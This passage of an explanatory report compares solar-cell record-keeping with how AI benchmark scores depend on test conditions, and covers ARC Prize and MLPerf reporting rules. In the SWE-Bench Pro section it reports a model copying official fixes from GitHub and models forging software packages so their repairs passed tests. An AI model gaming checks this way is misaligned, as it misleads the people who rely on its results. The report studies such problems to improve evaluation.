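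The record lists can therefore be strict but have little control over what researchers publish elsewhere. Emery told Solar Daily that the measurement laboratories have "exactly zero enforcement" and depend on peer pressure, because other researchers won't believe a record until an independent laboratory confirms it. This pressure is probably strongest for record claims. A paper reporting 12% efficiency for a new material may never attract the same scrutiny, even if the true figure is 10%.

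### Test centres that measure their own cells

Even in the lists, some cells were measured by the laboratory that made them. Green and colleagues mark the 47.6% and 47.1% concentrator cells with the footnote "Not measured at an external laboratory." Fraunhofer ISE and NREL are recognised test centres, so each could measure its own cell. In Version 66, ten of the 17 entries in the concentrator table have this footnote, compared with four of the 22 in the main table of single-junction cells.

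The footnote does not mean that the cells' designers tested their own cells. Emery said his measurement group at NREL was "firewalled" from the people who made cells there. The group that compiled the efficiency tables, which came from five institutions in 2016, also had to agree on every new entry. A separate measurement team can resist pressure from colleagues who want a record. But if its equipment gives results that are slightly too high, only a comparison with another laboratory is likely to reveal the error.

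The test centres had already encountered this problem with concentrators. Emery explained in 2016 that measurement errors grew as efficiencies rose, and that a 45% cell and a 48% cell were within each other's error range. The centres had also found that certain procedures at some laboratories gave efficiencies that were too high. Emery therefore wanted several laboratories to measure any cell above 45%.

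AIST, a Japanese test centre, confirmed the 46% record that Fraunhofer ISE and two French partners set in 2014. The tables list only one test centre for each of the two higher records since then, 47.1% and 47.6%, and in both cases it is the maker's own institute. There is no sign that either result is wrong, but the tables show less outside checking for these two cells than for the 46% cell.

Green and colleagues mark every perovskite entry in Version 66 either as an initial result or as one whose stability nobody investigated. By contrast, they list an amorphous silicon cell at 10.2% efficiency after 1,000 hours under one sun at 50 °C. Because perovskites tend to degrade, a cell's condition when tested can matter as much as the light, but the tables note this in a footnote rather than a separate list. Someone comparing the 27.3% perovskite cell with the 27.8% silicon cell could easily miss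 the footnote.

Published studies do not always contain the data that a fuller record would need. *Critical analysis on the quality of stability studies* (Tiihonen, Miettunen and colleagues, 2018) examined 261 ageing tests of perovskite and dye-sensitised cells and found that about half used only one sample. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn perovskite papers into a database. Stability data were the least reliable category, because papers often give the test conditions only in a figure or a supplement. When a paper left out a stability condition, the models' most common mistake was to invent one.

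### How the press reported the 47.1% cell

NREL (2020) opened its announcement of a six-junction cell with an efficiency of "nearly 50%". The next paragraph gave the exact figure, 47.1% under concentrated light, and the one-sun record of 39.2%, set by a variation of the same cell. The concentration, 143 suns, appeared only in the title of the scientific paper.

Of eight news reports, Semiconductor Today's *NREL six-junction solar cell sets efficiency records* (2020) stated the test condition most carefully, giving both efficiencies and both light levels in the headline. Three others gave the condition in the first sentence: Electronics Online's *Six-junction solar cell sets world records for efficiency* (2020), Himmelstein's *Solar cell efficiency record set by NREL* (2020) and Renewables Now's *NREL Scientists Make Six-Junction Solar Cell with 47.1% Efficiency* (2020). The Renewables Now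 headline gave the 47.1% figure without the condition.

*Six-junction solar cell breaks two world records for efficiency* (2020), on the trade site optics.org, mentioned concentrated light in its second sentence. But its subheading labelled the 39.2% as a one-sun result and gave the 47.1% no label, so a reader might take 47.1% to be the cell's general efficiency.

The other three reports described the test light later in the text. ZME Science compared "nearly 50%" with the 15% to 23% of typical solar cells before mentioning concentrated light in its fourth paragraph. Measured under one sun, the new cell leads a 23% cell by about 16 percentage points rather than 24. RenewEconomy's *Scientists set new solar power efficiency record at almost 50 per cent* did not explain the test light until its fifteenth paragraph.

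CleanTechnica's *US Scientists Create New Solar Cell That Blows Past Theoretical Limit* explained the concentrated light about halfway through. The limit in its headline is 33%, which applies to single-junction cells in ordinary sunlight, but NREL's cell has six junctions. The one-sun version also exceeds 33%, so the headline's claim didn't depend on concentrated light. The headline is misleading because it compares cells with different numbers of junctions, which the efficiency tables also list separately.

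All eight reports eventually gave both efficiencies and linked each one to its kind of light. This is probably the clearest benefit of having two classes of record. Because the 39.2% was a record in its own class, NREL had a reason to announce it and journalists had a reason to repeat it. On a single list, it would have ranked below dozens of concentrator measurements, and the announcement might have left it out. But the reports all relied on the same press release, so we can't tell from them how often journalists would look up a missing condition themselves.

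Headlines are less dependable. NREL announced an earlier concentrator cell under the title *NREL demonstrates 45.7% efficiency for concentrator solar cell*, and the first sentence of the announcement specified 234 suns. ACHR News, a trade publication for the heating and cooling industry, replaced "concentrator" with "new" in its headline, *NREL Demonstrates 45.7 Percent Efficiency for New Solar Cell* (2015). The new headline is accurate, but it no longer indicates that the result was for concentrated light.

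A headline can also present a record in one class as a general record. In December 2020, the Independent published Cuthbertson's *Solar power world record set with 'miracle material' perovskite*. NREL had reached 39.2% under one sun eight months earlier, and the best perovskite cell of any kind in the 2025 tables, a tandem with silicon, has an efficiency of 34.85%. The perovskite record must therefore have been for a particular type of cell.

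### A disputed record from 2008

A dispute between two US government bodies helps distinguish the effect of keeping separate lists from the effect of independent measurement. In 2007, a project funded by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, claimed a record efficiency of 42.8%. The following year NREL announced a record of 40.8%, and readers of Greentech Media asked how a lower figure could be a record (Greentech Media, *NREL, DARPA Both Claim Record Solar Efficiency*).

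Both teams had used concentrated light, about 20 suns for DARPA's cells and more than 300 for NREL's, so a list that separated concentrators from one-sun cells would have put the two claims together. The important difference was that the DARPA team had added up the efficiencies of parts tested separately instead of measuring a complete device. John Geisz, who led the NREL work, pointed out that the total would not necessarily match the efficiency of the assembled cell. No authorised laboratory had confirmed the total either.

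The requirement for independent confirmation therefore disqualified the 42.8% figure, and would have done so however the lists were arranged. A Defense Department press officer agreed that the two measurements were not comparable and that the DARPA cell still awaited its "real evaluation", but said the department continued to claim a world record. Peer pressure seems to have had less effect on the press office than it has on researchers who need their colleagues to believe them.

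## Which test conditions change an AI score, and by how much?

Six test conditions can each move an AI score by more than ten percentage points: the token budget, the number of attempts, feedback on those attempts, the tools, the harness, and prior exposure to the questions. The size of each effect depends on the tasks and the model, so a change that matters a great deal on one benchmark may hardly matter on another. For the same reason, no single factor could convert AI scores from one condition to another, the way one does for solar concentrators.

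### Token budget

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. If the budget runs out before the model finishes, the attempt counts as a failure. Extra tokens help when a model can use them to try another approach, run its code or check its answer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on samples from five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results from two sets of hacking tasks, which covered ten models, including some of the same six. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the five benchmarks, and were 50 million and 100 million on the hacking tasks. Each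 model attempted every task five times under each condition.

All six models used the same simple harness on the main benchmarks. When a run grew too long for a model's working memory, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

One long run also shows what would have happened with a smaller budget. For each run i, the researchers recorded its best score, s_i, and the number of tokens, κ_i, that the model had used when it first reached that score. The average score at a budget of t tokens, over N runs, is then

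$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the last term is 1 if the run reached its best score within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens is a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million. By this definition the score can never fall as the budget grows, even if a model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one.

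The table compares the usual published budget for each benchmark with the raised one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
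| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each FrontierMath task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain on that benchmark is fewer than one and a half extra tasks.

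The two smallest gains probably have different causes. SWE-Bench Pro already had a generous token budget, and the study less than doubled it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, starts from a smaller budget and reports that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. Extra tokens may not help a model that lacks the medical knowledge, although McFadyen and colleagues say that their harness or the grading model could also be responsible.

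### Why a low budget understates a model

Most of the solar measurement errors described earlier made results too high, but a low token budget makes an AI model look less capable than it is, because some runs end before the model has had time to succeed.

Token limits affect scores most on long tasks. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the hacking tests, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

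AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Newer models benefit more from larger token budgets. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on hacking tasks. With more tokens, they solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. The budget therefore affects how fast AI seems to be improving as well as how good each model looks. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Comparing an old model at the lower budget with a new one at the higher budget would exaggerate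 the progress between them.

A low-budget score is correct for that budget but misleading when quoted as the most a model can do. One check is whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores for all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens.

### Number of attempts

Models rarely produce exactly the same output twice, so a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs the model n times on a task and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

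$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every run failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice of k runs contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one.

Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 runs. For one attempt, the estimate is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures:

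$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 92\%$$

A model with exactly a 30% chance of success on every run would succeed at least once in five runs 83% of the time. The estimate of 92% differs because ten runs are a small sample. Such estimates vary from one set of ten runs to another, but on average they match the true value.

A benchmark score is the average over all its tasks, so you can't work out a model's pass@5 from its pass@1, or the reverse. If one model always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task in 3 of 10 runs, both have a pass@1 of 30%. But the first model's pass@5 is still 30%, while the second's is 92%.

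Pass@k gives a model credit if any of its k attempts is right, but a user would still have to find that attempt. A programmer can often do this by running tests on each version of the code, while a patient with five different answers to a medical question usually can't tell which one is right.

Five attempts also tend to cost about five times as much as one. McFadyen and colleagues removed this advantage by fixing the total number of tokens and comparing one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam was 41.7% for the single run and 60.6% for the ten, and on SWE-Bench Pro it was 67.3% and 70.1%. A tenth of the budget is enough for a serious attempt at a short question, but a software repair may need most of the budget to finish one attempt. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than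 with one long one.

### Feedback on attempts

A model can also retry within one run, and its score then depends on whether it learns that its last answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested one condition in which the harness showed the model whether each answer was correct and ended the run after a fully correct one. In the other condition, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

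Repeated submission raised the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam from about 24% to about 50% with feedback (a gain of 25.2 percentage points), and from about 24% to about 33% without it (a gain of 9.3 points).

Feedback shows a model which answers are wrong, so it can rule them out and keep looking. Without feedback, a model often stops looking once it has an answer. On this exam, 98% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and 2% ended because it ran out of tokens.

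Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because a run without feedback counted as a success if any of its answers was right, including one the model had since abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

Feedback mattered less on other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, perhaps because a model can already learn a lot by running the code. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and HealthBench, the differences were between 2 and 4 points, and none was statistically significant.

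Whether feedback is a fair condition depends on what the score is for. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with code or formal proofs. Someone who asks a model a difficult factual question generally has no answer key, so the score without feedback is the better guide for that use.

### Tools

Tools can let a model run code, edit files or search the web. They can make up for a weakness, as a calculator does for poor arithmetic. They can also give the model the answer, and then the benchmark no longer tests the skill its designers had in mind.

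Models can look up answers to SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks come from public software projects, and the original repairs are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

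The effect of internet access depends on whether a model uses it to contact code-sharing sites. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did so in only 5% of its runs with access on the revised set of 642 tasks. The revised benchmark blocks every connection except the one to the model.

Blocking the internet created another problem. Some models that couldn't download a software package forged one on the test machine, and their repairs then passed the tests there. Dan and colleagues now copy each repair to a clean machine before grading it, and several repairs that relied on forged packages failed there. Labeling the test conditions would not correct a forged package or a wrong cell area.

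### Harness

A harness determines which tools a model has and what happens after an error. GPT-6 Astra's official scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, but this is the result for only one model on one benchmark.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses across five models and three benchmarks. The table gives the results for two of the models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Codex and Claude Code are the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models.

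| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 60.3% | 30.2% |
| Codex | 55.6% | not tested |
| openJiuwen | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 52.4% | 34.9% |
| OpenHands | 49.2% | 57.1% |
| Claude Code | not tested | 49.2% |

Astra leads Claude by 30 points in PI but trails it by 8 in OpenHands, so an accurate score could support choosing either model.

Costs vary even more than scores. Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also scored lower. DeepSeek Harness has 26 tools to PI's four, and Astra made more than four times as many model calls there.

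Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so luck may explain some of the differences. Astra solved only five more tasks in PI than in DeepSeek Harness. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, which would be much harder to explain by chance.

A harness can decide a result, as one example shows. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image. In two harnesses, openJiuwen and PI, it started an image editor with a command that would never finish. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model then found its mistake and completed the task. PI has no default time limit, so the model received no further output and failed at the 40-minute deadline. Astra sets its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it does well there.

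In other comparisons, the harness affected token use and cost much more than accuracy. Dan and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on their revised benchmark. For two of the models, the best and worst scores were less than 2 points apart, and for the third they were 7.5 points apart. Kimi K3, one of the first two, still used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) also found little effect on accuracy, although Claude Code and Codex could cost twice as much as a basic harness. Vats and Golev (2026) compared two models in three harnesses in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. According to Li and colleagues, that study found differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, with only small changes in the pass rate.

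Task difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. Dan and colleagues' two steadier models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so changing the harness could raise their scores only slightly. On Terminal-Bench 4, no combination solved much more than 60%.

The effect of the harness can also reverse between versions of a model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected published results in a common format, including some from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code harness and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. A correction based on one version would have made the other version's score less accurate.

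### Harnesses and safety scores

Developers also use benchmarks to measure whether a model is safe, usually by sending it questions directly. In practice, many companies put the model inside a harness, also called a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers in total. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

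Averaged over all the tests, 75.9% of the direct answers counted as safe. Two scaffolds made little difference. The average was 75.1% when the model could reason in steps and use simple tools, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised each answer.

The third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average to 68.6%. It has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each separately, and combine the answers. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but the smaller questions usually left out the answer options, so the model had to match its results to the options at the end. The score on the truthfulness benchmark fell by 19 points.

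This drop may not mean that the models became less safe. To check how much the format matters, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. On the bias questions, the corresponding figures were 94.3% and 99.2%. Software graded the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading.

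The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4's score by 18.8 points. A company using one of these models in a map-reduce scaffold would learn very little from the average or from the model's score in a direct test.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the test software, which could have affected its results. With Opus 4.6 excluded, map-reduce still lowered the average safety score, but by 5.6 points rather than 7.3.

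### Prior exposure to the questions

Exposure to the test questions during training is harder to report than the other conditions, because a tester often doesn't know what was in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between exposure to a copy of the question, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, and a later discussion of the benchmark. Even if a model has memorised a question, this may not change its answer.

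Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated the effect of contamination by comparing scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the original wording should do better on the originals. Some paraphrases are harder than the originals for every model, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap for a model without the extra training.

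The method was first checked on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After the correction, those models scored about 19 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions did not. The method misses a model that has memorised the paraphrases, though a third set of newly written questions exposed such memorisation.

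Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 publicly released models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has had similar exposure to the original questions, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same, but it changes when one model has had much more exposure than the rest. On a school mathematics benchmark, one deliberately contaminated model dropped 17 places when the researchers switched to paraphrases.

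These 47 models date from around the time of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and are much weaker than today's leading models. The result also applies only to rankings, so a model could be ranked correctly and still have a score that is several points too high.

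## Which AI benchmarks already keep separate records?

ARC Prize and MLPerf both publish separate results for different test conditions. ARC Prize itself runs the tests for its official scores and labels ARC-AGI-3 results by harness, but its testing policy doesn't require companies to repeat the label when they quote a score. MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware and software, relies on companies to test their own systems. Its much stricter publicity rules require anyone who compares two results to name the main differences in how the companies obtained them.

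### How ARC Prize split its records in 2024

In 2024, ARC Prize ran a contest with cash prizes on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants' programs had to solve hidden grid puzzles without internet access and with limited computing power. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that with unlimited computing power, a program could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying one combination of simple operations after another.

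These rules excluded the best-known models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which run on their developers' computers and so need an internet connection. ARC Prize therefore opened a second board, ARC-AGI-Pub, which had no prizes. Entrants could use the internet and as much computing power as they liked, as long as a run cost no more than $10,000. The main score came from public tasks, and ARC Prize checked it on a new semi-private set.

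| Entry | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt (using GPT-4o) | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps are very different. Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine several programs for each puzzle and then selected the most promising. This method scored 3 points higher than icecuber, a winning program from a 2020 contest, on the public tasks and 26 points higher on the semi-private ones.

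ARC Prize didn't know why most entries did worse on the semi-private tasks. The public tasks might have been easier, or developers might have tuned their programs to them. The language models could also have been trained on the solutions, which were on GitHub. Greenblatt's score didn't fall, which suggests that the public tasks weren't simply easier, although both sets were small enough for chance to affect the scores.

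### The three boards today

By late 2025, organisations were quoting ARC-AGI scores in product launches and to raise money for start-ups. ARC Prize warned that these scores were not comparable, because testers chose different tasks and prompted the models differently. In November 2025, it announced a certification programme, ARC Prize Verified. Verified scores come only from hidden tasks, unlike the main scores on the 2024 public board.

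ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes three leaderboards. For the Verified Leaderboard, the foundation runs the tests itself on semi-private tasks. It mainly tests commercial models, and to qualify, a company's service must earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that such a company is under pressure to make its model useful for many purposes and is therefore less likely to tune it to one benchmark. Under this rule, an excellent model from a small laboratory might have no verified score.

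Each verified ARC Prize score comes from a single run, so a reader can't tell how much of a small lead is luck. Models have no extra tools by default. ARC Prize doesn't let them search the web, because a search could reveal the hidden tasks. It also requires companies to agree not to keep any task data that passes through their systems.

The Community Leaderboard is for everyone else. ARC Prize gives each entry a light review but doesn't normally verify the score. If an open-source entry looks exceptional, ARC Prize may audit its code and run it on the semi-private tasks. The run must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, of which ARC Prize will reimburse up to $2,500.

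ARC Prize then compares the entry's public and semi-private scores, and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones in the first version, about equally hard in the second and harder in the third. Icecuber's 22-point gap in 2024 would fail this check. The check is good at catching a program that depends heavily on the public tasks, but the 15-point limit on ARC-AGI-3 still allows a good deal of tuning to them.

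The third board is for the Kaggle competition, which uses a private set that only a few trusted parties can access. In 2026, ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs. In The Duck, a small open-source model plays the games by writing and running Python code, which models on the Verified Leaderboard can't do by default. Comparing The Duck's score with a verified one would therefore mix different hidden tasks and tools, even though both scores are for ARC-AGI-3.

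### The cost beside the score

ARC Prize publishes the cost of a run alongside the score. It calculates the cost from the retail price of the tokens, not from what the computation costs the model's developer. One sun is a fixed amount of light, but the amount of computation a dollar buys changes over time. If a company halves its prices, the reported cost of the same run also halves.

The policy limits any single run on the semi-private tasks to $10,000 and doesn't mention an exception. But all 12 runs in ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791. A verified score can therefore come from a run above the cap, and readers couldn't tell if ARC Prize published only the scores.

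### Why ARC-AGI-3 has two harnesses

ARC Prize originally reported ARC-AGI-3 scores from one deliberately generic harness. OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave two reasons why the model struggled to learn during a game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

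OpenAI ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other summarised older messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. The result isn't equivalent to a verified score, because OpenAI was testing its own model on public games. But both scores are for the same model on the same games, so the harness probably caused the difference.

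OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about what the score should measure. OpenAI recommended its own settings because they best match how people use the model in its products. ARC Prize wants to compare every company's models through the same interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through it. When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it kept this interface as the Standard harness, added the Provider Adapter, and promised to label both on its leaderboard.

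The Provider Adapter label covers more varied test conditions than the Standard label. If two companies each use their own memory features, a difference between their scores could come from the models or from the features. The solar concentrator table has a similar problem because it includes cells tested at 61 suns and at 665. But each solar entry lists the number of suns, while the Provider Adapter label doesn't specify how a company's features work.

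ARC Prize also tested Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. Astra built search programs and small software libraries for individual games. The human players used for comparison had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and they don't fall under either of the two labelled conditions.

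### What the ARC Prize badge covers

The maker of a verified entry may display an ARC Prize Verified badge beside the score, for example in a paper or a social media post. Nobody may put the badge next to an unverified result or alter it except to resize it, and it must be at least 30 pixels high. The rules don't require the maker to name the harness, reasoning effort or cost.

A company can therefore quote a verified score without stating the test conditions and still follow the badge rules. ARC Prize asks more of people who publish unverified scores. They should name the data they used, explain how they ran the test and make clear that the foundation did not verify the result.

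The penalties are mainly for manipulating results. If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks, it will investigate, and its board will consult an independent academic panel before recommending action. The foundation can remove the result, publicly declare it invalid and permanently ban the entrant, which are serious penalties for a company that wants to advertise its scores. The policy doesn't mention any penalty for failing to report a harness.

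AI companies also help fund the foundation, and five of them sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize discloses these donations and says donors have no influence over testing. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models.

### MLPerf's divisions and categories

MLPerf is a set of speed tests run by MLCommons, an industry association. A score might be the number of queries a computer system answers per second, or the time it takes to train a model. MLCommons fixes the data and the quality the system must reach, so the score measures the system's speed, not the model's intelligence.

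A system can look faster because it runs a smaller model. For example, the same chip might answer 1,000 questions per second with one model and 2,000 with another half the size. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two divisions that deal with this problem. In the Closed division, every company has to use the same model as MLCommons' reference version. In the Open division, a company can retrain the model or use a different one, which lets it show new techniques but makes the results harder to compare.

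MLCommons publishes a separate results table for each division. Its 2024 submission rules included a Network division for data-centre systems that receive queries over a network.

Within each division, MLCommons sorts results by whether customers can get the system:

- **Available** systems are on sale or for rent. The supplier must have a price and must already have shipped or rented the system to at least one outside customer.
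- **Preview** systems are not yet available, but the company commits to submitting them as Available by a deadline.
- **Research, Development or Internal** systems contain experimental parts or parts that a company uses only in-house.

A company that submits a result in the Preview category must show that the finished product is at least as fast by the next round of submissions, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. If it doesn't, MLCommons marks the Preview result as invalid. XPU.pub (2025) reported that Google had updated a previewed image-generation score for its Trillium chip, but criticised Google for not testing the chip more thoroughly.

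### Competitors check the results

Companies run the MLPerf tests themselves and send MLCommons their results, logs and code. Each company must then review at least one other entry and may examine all of them. Reviewers have about a week to file objections. If the committee upholds an objection and rejects the company's correction, it can ask the company to withdraw the entry or move it to the Open division.

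The committee consists largely of people from the competing companies, who may vote on their own entries. MLCommons relies on a "balance of interests" to keep the process fair. Rivals have good reason to look for each other's mistakes and the expertise to find them. But the discussions and votes are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies excuse each other's errors. The committee may also waive an error if it changes performance by less than 2% in total and doesn't affect the ranking.

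Despite the scrutiny, a record 24 organisations submitted results to the MLPerf Inference v6.0 round (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*).

### Rules for quoting MLPerf results

MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark and lets others use the name only if they follow its publicity rules. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any published result to name the company, the system and the benchmark version. A legible footnote must give the division and, for a verified result, an identification number that readers can look up.

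The rules for comparisons are stricter. Writers must use the main text, table or chart, not just a footnote, to state any difference in division, availability category, benchmark version, number of chips or verified status. If they compare an Open result with a Closed one, they must also explain every way the Open result breaks the Closed rules. The guidelines forbid some comparisons, including any between an MLPerf result and a result from a different benchmark.

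The number of chips can change a comparison a great deal. AIwire (2025) reported that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system had up to 30 times the throughput of an earlier system, the H200 NVL8, on a large language model. The new system has 72 chips and the old one has eight, or a ninth as many. Per chip, the increase is therefore about

$$\frac{30}{72/8} \approx 3.3$$

A customer buying a whole rack may care about the figure of 30, while someone comparing the two generations of chip needs the 3.3. In another comparison, XPU.pub divided a 32-chip system's result by four to compare it with an eight-chip system that used newer AMD chips. The newer chips came out 10% faster, although this calculation ignores any speed lost when several machines work together.

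MLCommons' guidelines require the word "unverified" beside any result that a company did not submit for review. AIwire included the word when it reported Nvidia's figure of nearly 900,000 tokens per second for another test, but it called the result an "unverified submission", which is a contradiction under MLCommons' definition. The guidelines also require a warning with any comparison between verified and unverified results, because the testers may have used different methods. AIwire wrote that no other system had come close to Nvidia's result, but did not include the warning with that comparison.

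Companies can also highlight their most favorable results without breaking the rules. After the April 2026 round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found these claims hard to compare because the companies had used different systems, models and scenarios. A buyer could therefore be unsure which system to choose even if every claim followed the messaging rules.

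### Has MLCommons enforced its publicity rules?

MLCommons appears never to have publicly named a company for breaking the messaging rules. Anyone can report a suspected violation by email. If MLCommons confirms it, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also demand a correction, criticise the company publicly or bar it from future rounds. For repeated violations, it can permanently mark the company's results as non-compliant.

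Most of this process happens in private, so a company could correct an advertisement without anyone outside noticing. The lack of public cases might mean that companies follow the rules, that MLCommons settles violations quietly, or that it rarely pursues them. MLCommons is more open about the results themselves. It says it sometimes changes or invalidates published results, and it keeps a public log when it does.

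Most of the penalties would also have little effect on a news outlet because, unlike a chip company, it has no results to submit to the next round. The rules are therefore best suited to controlling the original press release, where many misleading comparisons may start.

### An older example from processor testing

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has two kinds of official processor result, "base" and "peak". They differ in the settings used for the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. In a base test, testers must use a common set of compiler settings for all the programs, while in a peak test they may choose the best settings for each one. In one test from SPEC (2023), a Dell server scored 9.08 on one program with base settings and 9.74 with peak settings. Testers must disclose the base result, but the peak result is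 optional.

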